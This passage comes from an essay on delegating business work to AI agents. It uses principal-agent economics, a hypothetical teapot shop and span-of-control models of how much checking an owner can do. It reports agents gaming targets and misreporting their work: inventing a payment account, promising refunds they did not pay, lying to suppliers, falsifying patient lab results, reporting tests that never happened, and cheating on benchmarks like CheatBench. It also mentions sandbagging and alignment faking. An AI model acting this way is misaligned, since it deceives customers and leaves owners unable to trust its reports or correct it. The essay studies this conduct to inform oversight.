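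Longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones, unlike in METR's tasks. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The owner therefore cannot use the time a job would take her to predict whether an agent will manage it. A high score also would not mean that agents could replace a freelancer altogether. Brand and Burnham note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that projects in such tests arrive well defined and self-contained, whereas a working designer also has to find out what the client wants.

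### When several agents beat one

Adding agents brings more hours of work and more specialised roles, but also more chances for misunderstanding. Three agents that all talk to each other have 3 links between them, and ten have 45. For Xian and colleagues, the central question in designing such systems is whether the gain from specialists outweighs the extra coordination failures. They add that teams are easier to manipulate than a single model, because one defective member can mislead the others.

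Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends largely on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into parallel parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also helped less once a single agent could do nearly half the tasks. The models in the study are now old, and better ones may lose less in coordination, but the difference between parallel and sequential work should persist.

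In the shop, five agents could each get quotes from a different courier and send them to a sixth agent. Negotiating with the chosen courier works better with a single agent that has the full message history. A critic is often the most useful second agent because it checks the work without dividing it up.

### Agents in charge of a business

Running a shop combines all these stages for weeks at a time. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people filled the shelves. Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers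 talk it into discounts, and for a while told them to pay into an account it had made up.

In the second phase, reported that December, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of customers and stock, and opened more shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Much of the improvement came from procedure, such as requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. A second agent acting as chief executive helped much less, because it was as easy to persuade as the first. A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 after journalists talked it into giving away stock, including a PlayStation.

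Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. In the first version (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the best model averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human tester. Every model still had runs that failed, often because it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a later version that simulates a full year. It reached that balance partly by promising refunds that it did not pay and by lying to suppliers, so the balance alone was a poor guide to whether a business owner would want to use it.

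The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with agents in every role, as he described in *Wired* in 2025. They did little until he prompted them, and then they kept going after they should have stopped. After he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the $30 of credit he had bought. The chief technology officer agent reported user tests that had never happened. The company still had a working prototype of a web app within about three months.

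All these models are now out of date, so the sums of money are a poor guide to what a current agent would earn. The improvement between Project Vend's phases is more informative. It fits the arithmetic of error repair, although better models, better records and compulsory checks arrived together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Which work comes back finished

The research group Epoch AI tested current models on its own office work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, which the group marked by its standards for staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported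 that their successors still did not meet the standard for an employee. A model can meet most of the criteria for a task without finishing it. If an article is well written but has a wrong chart, someone still needs to find the chart and fix it.

Agents' results differ widely even within one workplace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of new models but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. Technical work and coding are evidently not always suitable for agents.

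Agents are further behind on work that depends on judgement. As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has few tasks of this kind, so nobody can say how fast the gap will close. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work at the company, with agents carrying out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

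In the teapot shop, an agent can now be expected to finish jobs that start from existing records and have a clear right answer: sorting the complaints, matching them to couriers, collecting quotes, updating customer records and filing claims for damaged parcels. It can also build a small program to track breakages if someone can test it. A new box design, an advert video or an article about the shop will more often be a draft that a person has to correct. Agents do not yet reliably decide whether the fragile teapot is worth selling despite its breakages, bargain with someone determined to take advantage of them, or run the shop unattended for months.

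## Why a delegated goal can be pursued in the wrong way

Some failures in agent-run shops came from a lack of skill, and better models will fail this way less often. But a very capable agent can still do something its principal did not want. If the owner of the teapot shop asks for fewer refunds, an agent could reduce them by packing the teapots better or by making the refund form so long that customers give up. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with managers and employees as the agents.

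### What it costs to rely on someone else

Jensen and Meckling assume that principal and agent each look after their own interests. Suppose the owner hires a manager on a fixed salary. Haggling with the kiln tires the manager, but the owner keeps the savings, so the manager may accept the first price. The paper opens with Adam Smith's remark that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it with the same "anxious vigilance" as partners watch over their own.

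The three agency costs are monitoring, the manager's guarantees and the loss that remains despite both. Monitoring includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as observation. A guarantee might be the manager's promise to repay the losses from any forbidden deal. Some loss usually remains because perfect control would cost more than it saved, so the owner does best by minimising the total of all three costs.

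Suppose an unsupervised manager's poor decisions cost the shop $1,000 a month. If the owner spends $300 worth of her time on checking, the loss falls to $400, and the total cost is $700. If she spends $600, the loss falls only to $250, and the total cost rises to $850. Of these options, she should choose the $300 of checking and accept $400 in losses from bad decisions.

Delegating to an AI agent has the same three costs in a different form. The owner monitors the agent through spending caps, approval rules and records of what it did. The agent has no assets to pledge, so any guarantee has to come from its developer or another company. The remaining loss comes more from instructions that leave out part of what the owner wants than from laziness or self-interest.

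### Contracts and objectives with gaps

In theory, a principal could prevent every misunderstanding with a complete contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why nobody writes one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

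People leave gaps in contracts for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match most of them to reasons an AI system's objective is incomplete.

| Why a contract has gaps | Why an AI objective has gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every situation | Designers cannot foresee every situation either |
| Drafting more terms takes time and money | Specifying more of the objective takes engineering work |
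| A court could not verify some things, such as whether a shop assistant was friendly | No known training method can teach some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the objective later |

One paper concludes that errors in an AI's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of its examples, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race.

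Their paper is about reward functions, the numerical scores that developers use in training, whereas the teapot shop's owner writes a sentence. A modern agent depends on both, since training shapes its habits before the owner gives it any instruction, and a gap in either can lead it to do something the owner didn't intend. Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimising. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code. After this training, the model also suggested that a user who had trouble with their spouse hire an assassin.

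Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If someone puts a vase in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because a broken vase would bring blame and perhaps a bill. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A rule against breaking things would not be enough, because breaking the vase could be justified if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed. The robot would need a way to work out what people would think is right in each situation.

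Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and would usually recognise that the vase should not be broken. It is harder to tell whether an agent would act on this when the vase is in the way of its goal.

### When only part of the job is measured

Some of an agent's work is usually easier to measure than the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when a principal rewards only the measurable part, the agent can put less effort into the rest. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers paid for each item they produce may make more items of lower quality or neglect the machines.

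In a simplified version of the model, an agent divides attention between two tasks so as to get the largest value of

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the attention given to each task, a₁ and a₂ are the rewards per unit of attention, and C is what the total effort costs the agent. If nobody can measure task 2, then a₂ is zero, and any reward for task 1 draws all the attention there. Under a fixed wage both rewards are zero. A worker who is willing to do a normal day's work then has no reason to favour either task and can divide the day as the employer asks. A fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus even when the employer has a good measure of output. The harder it is to measure the other tasks competing for the agent's time, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one.

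Suppose the teapot shop's agent can write honest or misleading adverts. The misleading ones bring in more money this month but cause harm that the month's accounts do not show, such as later refunds, lost repeat customers and damage to the shop's reputation.

| Way of selling | Measured profit | Unmeasured harm | Real value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Misleading | 120 | 50 | 70 |

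An agent told only to raise profit chooses misleading adverts because they earn 120 rather than 100. The owner sees profit rise by 20, but she is actually 30 worse off. If a more inventive agent finds a tactic that earns 150 and does 120 of harm, it will choose that, and the real value falls to 30. The better the agent is at finding ways to raise profit, the more she can lose from an instruction that leaves out harm.

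She can change the agent's choice without measuring all the harm. If her measure subtracts a share s of the harm, misleading adverts score 120 − 50s, which is less than 100 when s is above 0.4. Subtracting three months of refunds from each campaign's profit might be enough. The inventive tactic scores 150 − 120s, so s must be above about 0.42 to rule it out.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they optimised language models to compete for customers in a simulated market. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception increased even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Because the experiment changed the models through optimisation, the results apply more to how developers train agents than to the effect of a one-sentence instruction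 from a shop owner.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other remedies besides weaker rewards. A principal can restrict what the agent may do, for example by allowing adverts to make only claims that appear on the product sheet. A principal can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The owner could give one agent a target for posting parcels on time and give complaints to a second agent that has no target. Splitting jobs is cheap with AI because she does not have to hire a second person. Splitting doesn't help with the adverts, though, because the sentence that misleads the customer is also the one that wins the sale.

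### How an AI agent differs from an employee

An AI agent removes some of the problems that economists worried about. It costs money to run but needs no wage, and it does not work slowly to get more free time. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But they add that in controlled experiments, models have deliberately done badly on tests and reasoned about pretending to share their developers' aims.

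An agent can work against its principal without having selfish motives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" when its stated objective differs from what people want, so it can meet the objective and still serve them badly. The adverts are an example, since the agent gains nothing for itself by misleading customers.

An AI agent may also pursue a flawed measure harder than a person would. If the measure is sales, a human copywriter might stop after five versions of an advert, while an agent can try five hundred in an afternoon and keep whichever sells best. The agent is therefore more likely to find a version that sells by misleading people.

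Employees also learn a workplace's unspoken norms from their colleagues. A new assistant in the teapot shop would soon notice that the owner never sells a chipped pot as perfect and always gives regular customers the benefit of the doubt. An agent may know how shops usually work, but it can learn this shop's habits only if someone has written them down or they are evident from the shop's records.

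The threat of punishment can also keep a human employee honest, but it may not deter an AI agent. Suppose a salesperson could raise their commission from 10 to 12 by misleading customers. If there is a 5% chance of being caught and losing a job worth 100 to them, the expected loss is 5, which outweighs the gain of 2. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, and any legal penalty falls on people or companies. The owner can switch to another model, but that deters the agent only if training has somehow given it a reason to avoid being replaced.

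Another remedy for human agents is to make them owners. A manager who buys the shop receives the profit but also bears the cost of lost customers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for an AI would be to give it the full set of human values behind the task, which nobody knows how to specify.

The company that built an AI agent also partly determines how it behaves. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation". The developer sets limits during training, the business writes instructions within those limits, and better instructions cannot widen them. Park gave language models 20 business dilemmas, each with two possible answers, and tested whether a change of context would reverse their advice. After Meta trained its Llama model to be safe and honest, the model was much less likely to change its recommendation, even when the context gave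 a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. In a separate test, the training changed whose interests the model's advice favoured.

This second principal can help the shop's owner or get in her way. A developer that trains its agent never to deceive customers saves her 30 in the advert example, even if she has asked only for profit. The same training could make the agent argue against a lawful business decision that she has good reasons for. She could explain her reasons to a human employee, renegotiate or change the incentives, but she can only use a commercial model within limits that the developer chose and may not disclose.

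### Approving every proposal and still losing control

Many owners will try to stay in charge by requiring their approval for everything important. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this may not work. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who knows much less than a subordinate will usually approve the subordinate's proposals, because overruling them could lead to something worse. The subordinate then has real authority even though the boss keeps the right to decide.

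In their model, the principal's expected profit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her own investigation

where E is the chance that she learns enough to choose for herself, e is the chance that the agent does, and B is the profit from her preferred option. The congruence parameter, α, is the share of that profit she can expect when the agent gets its preferred option instead. Suppose B is 100, e is 0.95 and α is 0.7.

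| Chance that the owner is well informed | How often the agent's choice decides the matter | Expected profit before the cost of her time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 66.5 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 83.3 |
| 90% | 9.5% | 96.7 |

An owner who approves every proposal without studying it is in the top row. She formally makes every decision, but the agent controls 95% of the outcomes. In the other 5%, nothing happens because neither has found a worthwhile option. Approving still makes sense each time, since it brings in 70 on average when the agent is informed, while choosing blindly could lose money. She loses control because she has not had time to learn about the alternatives.

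Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority from a manager to subordinates, including having too many people to supervise and having to decide quickly. An owner with a dozen fast agents faces both. Agents also prepare the information she uses to judge their proposals. If an agent shows her only three of nine couriers, it has already made most of the decision. Park makes the same point about AI systems that choose which options managers see and how to describe the trade-offs.

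With human subordinates, the boss gets more effort in return for this loss of control, because people search harder for good projects when they don't expect the boss to overrule them. An AI agent presumably searches just as hard however often its owner rejects its ideas, so an owner who approves everything saves time but gets no extra effort.

Aghion and Tirole also expect principals to keep decisions about matters they know well from experience, where a subordinate's research adds little. For the teapot shop, those are probably the range and the glazes rather than the timing of adverts. The owner can also let an agent start work without approval but keep the right to stop it, at some cost, if she finds a serious problem.

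### How often agents game their targets

AI researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to earn its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed measures from loopholes in the environment, though it notes that the two overlap. An agent that writes misleading adverts exploits a flawed measure of success, while one that edits the sales figures exploits a loophole that lets it change the records.

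*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used 40 simulated workplaces to test what happens when a performance target conflicts with a rule. The results now include models from 2026. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial while following ethical guidelines, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. The model MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and reported that it had applied "data quality corrections".

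Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8%. Li and colleagues ran each scenario once with an order to reach the target and once with the target described only as desirable. Some models broke the rules less often under the softer wording, but Grok 4.20 still broke them in 56.4% of those runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so slightly more often than under a direct order. An owner therefore can't rely on softer wording to stop an agent from breaking rules.

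Few of these violations came from ignorance of the rules. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own conduct, the models rated 61% to 96% of their violations as unethical, depending on the model. Context also mattered. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a very similar grant application.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents cheat on difficult assignments. Each test implies that the agent should do its own work but includes a clue to a forbidden shortcut, such as a file containing the answer. Finding the clue does not count as cheating, but trying to use it does. The table shows some of the nine agents compared. In the client work, the forbidden shortcut was a competitor's finished product.

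| Agent | Cheating rate, average of ten categories | Client work | Mathematical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 55% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 40% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 55% | 98% |

In one test, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's ability. After the checking program rejected seven designs, the agent found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the submission would misrepresent its own abilities, but opened the file in its next step.

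Both studies were designed to tempt agents to cheat, so their rates do not predict how often an agent would cheat in an ordinary week at the teapot shop. Li and colleagues also relied on AI judges without human checks. One could object that nobody told the agents in CheatBench to leave the files alone, and that using existing material is often good practice at work. Phan and colleagues reply that employers don't list every forbidden act either. The wording of a task does affect cheating. In a chess test, cheating fell sharply when one sentence was changed to ask for a show of ability against other players instead of a win against the best chess programs. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work often reduced cheating but did not reliably stop it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

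*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also found gaming, in simpler tests and without any special training to encourage it. It placed models in small text-based worlds with a visible score and a hidden safety goal. Leading models scored highly but failed the hidden goal. Training small models further with rewards did not fix this, because they settled on a high-scoring strategy before finding the safe one.

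However, giving an agent a goal does not automatically lead to deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compared models given a goal and a motive for concealment with models given the deceptive tactic itself, and found that the effects differed. Some alarming demonstrations of deception may therefore depend on how much of the plan the experimenters supplied.

### Whether better models will know what was meant

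A common reply is that these worries apply to crude optimisers, while a good language model reads an instruction as a sensible colleague would. If told to make a shop profitable, it would understand that fraud was not allowed and would ask when unsure.

Anthropic's Opus models provide the best current evidence that greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs of the test by Li and colleagues, but the test used only 40 scenarios, so the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. Claude Opus 5 averaged a 49% cheating rate across the nine CheatBench categories that tested actions, while Opus 5.5 averaged about 11%.

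But newer models are not reliably better. Li and colleagues compared newer models with their predecessors in nine model families and found lower violation rates in five and higher rates in four. Only two of the changes were statistically significant, and both were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT and from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok. On a matched set of CheatBench tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models from the same companies. The older models found fewer shortcuts and were less likely to use the ones they found.

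The reply therefore needs more than an agent that understands what someone meant. Most of the models in Li's study could recognise their misconduct afterwards, so the difference between Opus and the others probably lies more in how developers train agents to behave under pressure. The shop's owner can benefit from choosing her model carefully, but she would need to look at results for her kind of work, because Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at board games but cheated every time in client work.

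The evidence that agents will ask questions is weaker, because neither study measured it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a tendency to please and to follow instructions may make agents reluctant to challenge a request. Every question also takes up some of the time the owner hoped to save. An agent should ask when the chance that it has misunderstood, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, is greater than the cost of interrupting her. If there is a 10% chance that it has misread her wishes about a new box, and the wrong box would cost $200, the expected loss is $20, so a question that takes $5 worth of her time is worth asking. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $2, and the agent should carry on without asking.

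An agent can apply this rule only if it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that it shares the principal's aims, since such an agent loses little by being corrected. The number of questions would not be enough to show this, because an agent could ask about the colour of the ribbon and not mention the misleading advert.

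## How much agent work one person can check

Every question an agent asks and every result it hands over takes up some of the owner's time. She can rent more agents and run them through the night, but her working day stays the same length. The amount of agent work she can use therefore depends on how many minutes of her attention each job needs.

### Span of control

Economists use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one person can direct effectively. *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) explains differences in firm size by differences in managerial talent. In this theory, the more talented people become managers, the rest work for them, and better managers run larger firms. *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (Rosen, 1982) adds that firm size rises more than proportionally with the manager's talent, because a good decision at the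 top improves the work of everyone below.

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, looked more closely at how an expert who manages others spends their time. Workers learn to handle the most common problems and pass the rest to a specialist. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to work out in advance who can solve which problem. It also spares people with scarce knowledge from routine work, a principle known as management by exception. Chatterji and colleagues quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors and wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

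Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of Garicano's model that gives a simple formula for the span of control. Suppose each worker does one job a day, solves a share z of these jobs alone and asks the expert about the others. Each question takes a share h of the expert's day, whether or not she knows the answer. With n workers, she gets n(1 − z) questions a day, and her day is full when h × n × (1 − z) = 1. The number of workers she can support is therefore

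n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If the owner of the teapot shop works 500 minutes a day and each question takes her 50 minutes, then h is 0.1 and she can answer ten questions a day. If her workers solve 80% of their jobs, she can support 50 of them. If they solve 95%, their failure rate is a quarter as high, so her span is four times as large, at 200 workers.

With AI agents, it is more useful to count jobs than workers. An agent that finishes ten jobs a day brings the owner as many questions as ten people who finish one each, so five such agents would take up as much of her time as 50 such people. Faster agents therefore don't increase the amount of work she can oversee.

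### When agents do not report their failures

The formula relies on workers knowing when they are stuck. A shop assistant who can't identify a glaze will come and ask, but an agent may guess and report the job as done. If failed jobs look the same as finished ones, the owner has to check them all. Suppose each check takes a share v of her day and always reveals a failure, which then takes her as long to sort out as a question would have. Her limit becomes

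n = 1 / (h(1 − z) + v)

This illustrative extension does not come from Garicano or from Ide and Talamàs. The table uses the same 50 minutes per failure and adds 10 minutes per check, so v is 0.02.

| Share of jobs the agents get right | Jobs a day if agents report their failures | Jobs a day if she must check every result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 25 |
| 95% | 200 | 40 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 48 |
| 100% | No limit | 50 |

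At a 95% success rate, she spends 400 minutes on 40 checks and 100 minutes on two failures. Even with perfect agents, she could complete only 50 jobs a day, because she could not know they were perfect and would still have to check every job. Once agents are fairly reliable, she gains more from faster checks than from better agents. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% increases her daily total from 40 jobs to 48, while halving the time per check at 95% increases it to 67.

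She could also check only a random fifth of the results. If the agents are right 95% of the time, she can handle 200 jobs a day again, but about eight failures a day will go out unnoticed. That might be acceptable for product tags on the website but not for payments to the kiln.

### What changes when AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs put AI into an economy made up of these small hierarchies. Everyone in their model has the same amount of time, but people differ in knowledge, measured from 0 to 1 as the share of problems they can solve. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each. People can work alone, or a firm can hire one expert and as many workers as her time allows. Employers can see how much each person knows, and competition between firms removes all profit.

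Computing power becomes AI agents that all have the same knowledge and cannot solve every problem. There are more agents than people could supervise or consult, but there is also more work than the agents can do, so everyone has a job. Firms choose whether to use AI as workers, as advisers or not at all.

An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do, so it can take on jobs itself as well as give advice. Ide and Talamàs give the example of the payments company Klarna, which automated the work of more than 700 customer service agents. A non-autonomous agent can only advise, for example by suggesting replies to a person who is talking to a customer. Most real systems fall in between, and the agents in the teapot shop are closer to the autonomous kind.

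In their charts, Ide and Talamàs set h at 0.5 and spread people's knowledge evenly from 0 to 1. With those values, the model's equations give the incomes below, where 1 is the value of a finished job.

| Type of AI | Income of the least knowledgeable person | Income of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous, solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous, solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
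| Advice only, solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice only, solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI raises incomes at the top because experts can lead teams of cheap agents and spend their time on the problems the agents can't solve. A weak autonomous AI harms the people who know least, because it competes with them for routine work and draws the best experts away to supervise agents, leaving human workers with less knowledgeable people to ask. If the AI is capable enough, the least knowledgeable people gain, partly because they can turn to it for help. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose, because their work now sells for the price of renting an agent.

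Advice-only AI has nearly the opposite effect to autonomous AI. It helps the least knowledgeable people most because it solves problems for them without taking their jobs. It is also free in the model because some computers would otherwise go unused. The most knowledgeable people always earn less than they would with autonomous AI, because they have no agents to do routine work and may have to compete with the AI to give advice.

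Total output is higher with autonomous AI because agents that nobody is supervising or consulting can do jobs on their own instead of leaving computers idle. At the 85% level, each of these agents produces 0.85 of a job on average. The extra output goes to the owners of the computers as rent, so a larger total does not mean every worker is better off. Ide and Talamàs conclude that rules restricting autonomy would reduce inequality but also lose some output.

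The model also has an awkward implication for a person who runs a business with agents. A supervisor of autonomous agents earns

(s − a) / (h(1 − a))

where s is her knowledge and a is theirs. An expert who can solve 96% of problems earns 1.86 when she leads agents that solve 42.5%, compared with 1.35 before AI. If the agents improve to 85%, she can supervise nearly four times as many but earns only 1.47, because there are fewer problems that she can solve and they can't. Nobody in the model supervises agents that know more than she does. The owner of the teapot shop could reasonably supervise agents that choose glazes, but in tax law she is more like the worker who asks the AI for help.

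### Which results depend on the assumptions

In the model, everyone keeps a job only because there is always more work to do. Ide and Talamàs also consider a version in which computing power exceeds the available work, and in that version everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

The gains for the most knowledgeable people depend on questions being fairly quick to answer. If knowledge is spread evenly, h has to be below 0.75, and above that level autonomous AI can sometimes harm them. They always lose if the AI can solve every problem. The limit of two layers per firm matters less, because with more layers the most knowledgeable people still prefer autonomous AI and the least knowledgeable still prefer AI that only advises.

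For someone managing agents, the model's most doubtful assumption is that failure is visible. Workers in the model know when they need help, so nobody spends time checking. The extra output from autonomous AI comes largely from agents working with no human involved, and it is worth having only if someone can tell the good results from the bad. Advice-only AI depends less on the assumption because a person works on every job and may notice bad advice, though a worker who knows very little may not.

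The evidence Ide and Talamàs cite fits the model but does not test it directly. At a large company's customer support centre, an AI assistant that suggested replies raised the productivity of less skilled staff and did little for experienced staff, as the model predicts for AI that only advises. After ChatGPT appeared, job advertisements for entry-level office work fell while those for executives rose. The model predicts this shift when AI is autonomous but weak, though other changes in the economy could also have caused it.

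### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the time people have for checking. They compare what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. Cheaper computing keeps reducing the cost of doing the task. They write the cost of checking as

w × t / S

where w is the price of the checker's time, t is how long a mistake takes to reveal itself and S is the checker's experience. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reports an error within milliseconds. A bad investment in a start-up may take years to show.

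Experience helps because an expert can foresee a result without waiting for it. A good potter may be able to tell from a sample that a glaze will crack within six months. But good potters also charge more. If a potter with twice the experience takes half as long but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more.

Under this theory, a business can safely use agents for a task when agents are cheaper than people and the result is worth the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used AI products generated chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. They worry most about tasks that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. A business may still profit from using agents for these tasks because other people bear part of the harm from mistakes.

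They expect this gap to widen because computing keeps getting cheaper while human attention does not. People also learn to check work well by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. A junior accountant who never prepares accounts may not learn to spot false ones.

The theory explains well why cheap output may be worth little, but it doesn't measure how much checking people do or how quickly the cost of checking is changing. Its conclusion that verification is scarce is also partly true by definition, because verification includes only the checks that machines can't do. Once a program can carry out a check, such as running a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary execution. An owner's total checking time could therefore still fall if programs take over enough of it.

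A person can also save time by checking fewer intermediate steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who lets AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then reads only the report. Adding another AI step to this chain requires no extra checking, but it makes the report less likely to be right. A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because giving it to a person would break the chain and add another check.

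Suppose a job has three steps, the AI repeats any failed work, and the owner's checks catch every failure. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, checking the steps separately takes about 3.2 checks on average, while checking only the end result takes about 1.2. If each step succeeds only half the time, separate checks take 6 and checking only the end result takes 8, because the AI often has to redo all three steps. Checking only the end result takes fewer checks when each step succeeds more than about 58% of the time.

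Demirer and colleagues found that people use AI on runs of neighbouring steps. AI does a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps that suit it are scattered. These findings rely on task sequences that a GPT model produced for each occupation, some of which may be wrong.

A larger problem for the owner is that the final result may not reveal an early mistake. A letter to a courier can read well and still quote the price for the wrong size of box. Tomašev and colleagues proposed a rule that agents keep splitting a job until every piece can be checked. This would be more likely to catch the mistake, but it would take more of her time.

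### What she does with the time she saves

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which one bad part spoils the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, the value of the output is the quality of each task multiplied together, and a worker who automates some tasks can spend more time on the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the mathematics. If a job has N tasks, the worker has T hours, each hour adds one unit of quality and AI does k of the tasks at quality q, the output is

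q^k × (T / (N − k))^(N − k)

Suppose the owner divides ten hours equally among five tasks. Each reaches a quality of 2, and multiplying the five qualities gives an output of 32. She then gives three of the tasks to agents, which do them at a quality of 1.5. This leaves her five hours for each of the other two, and their quality reaches 5. Output rises to about 84, because the gain on her two tasks outweighs the loss on the other three.

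Checking reduces this gain. If each automated task takes her an hour to check, she has 3.5 hours for each of her own tasks, and the output is about 41. If each check takes an hour and a half, output falls to about 26, less than when she did everything herself. The calculation also favours automation, because it assumes that five hours of negotiating with the kiln produce two and a half times the quality of two hours.

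Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so businesses may do best to adopt several tools together. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can give more care to strategy. This benefit depends on the lawyer being able to trust the automated review.

### Whether agents can check agents

A second agent could do some of the owner's checking. Suppose she has 200 jobs a day, of which 5% fail, and checks a fifth of them herself. If the second agent catches 90% of the failures and has them corrected before she checks, the number that go out unnoticed will fall from eight a day to fewer than one.

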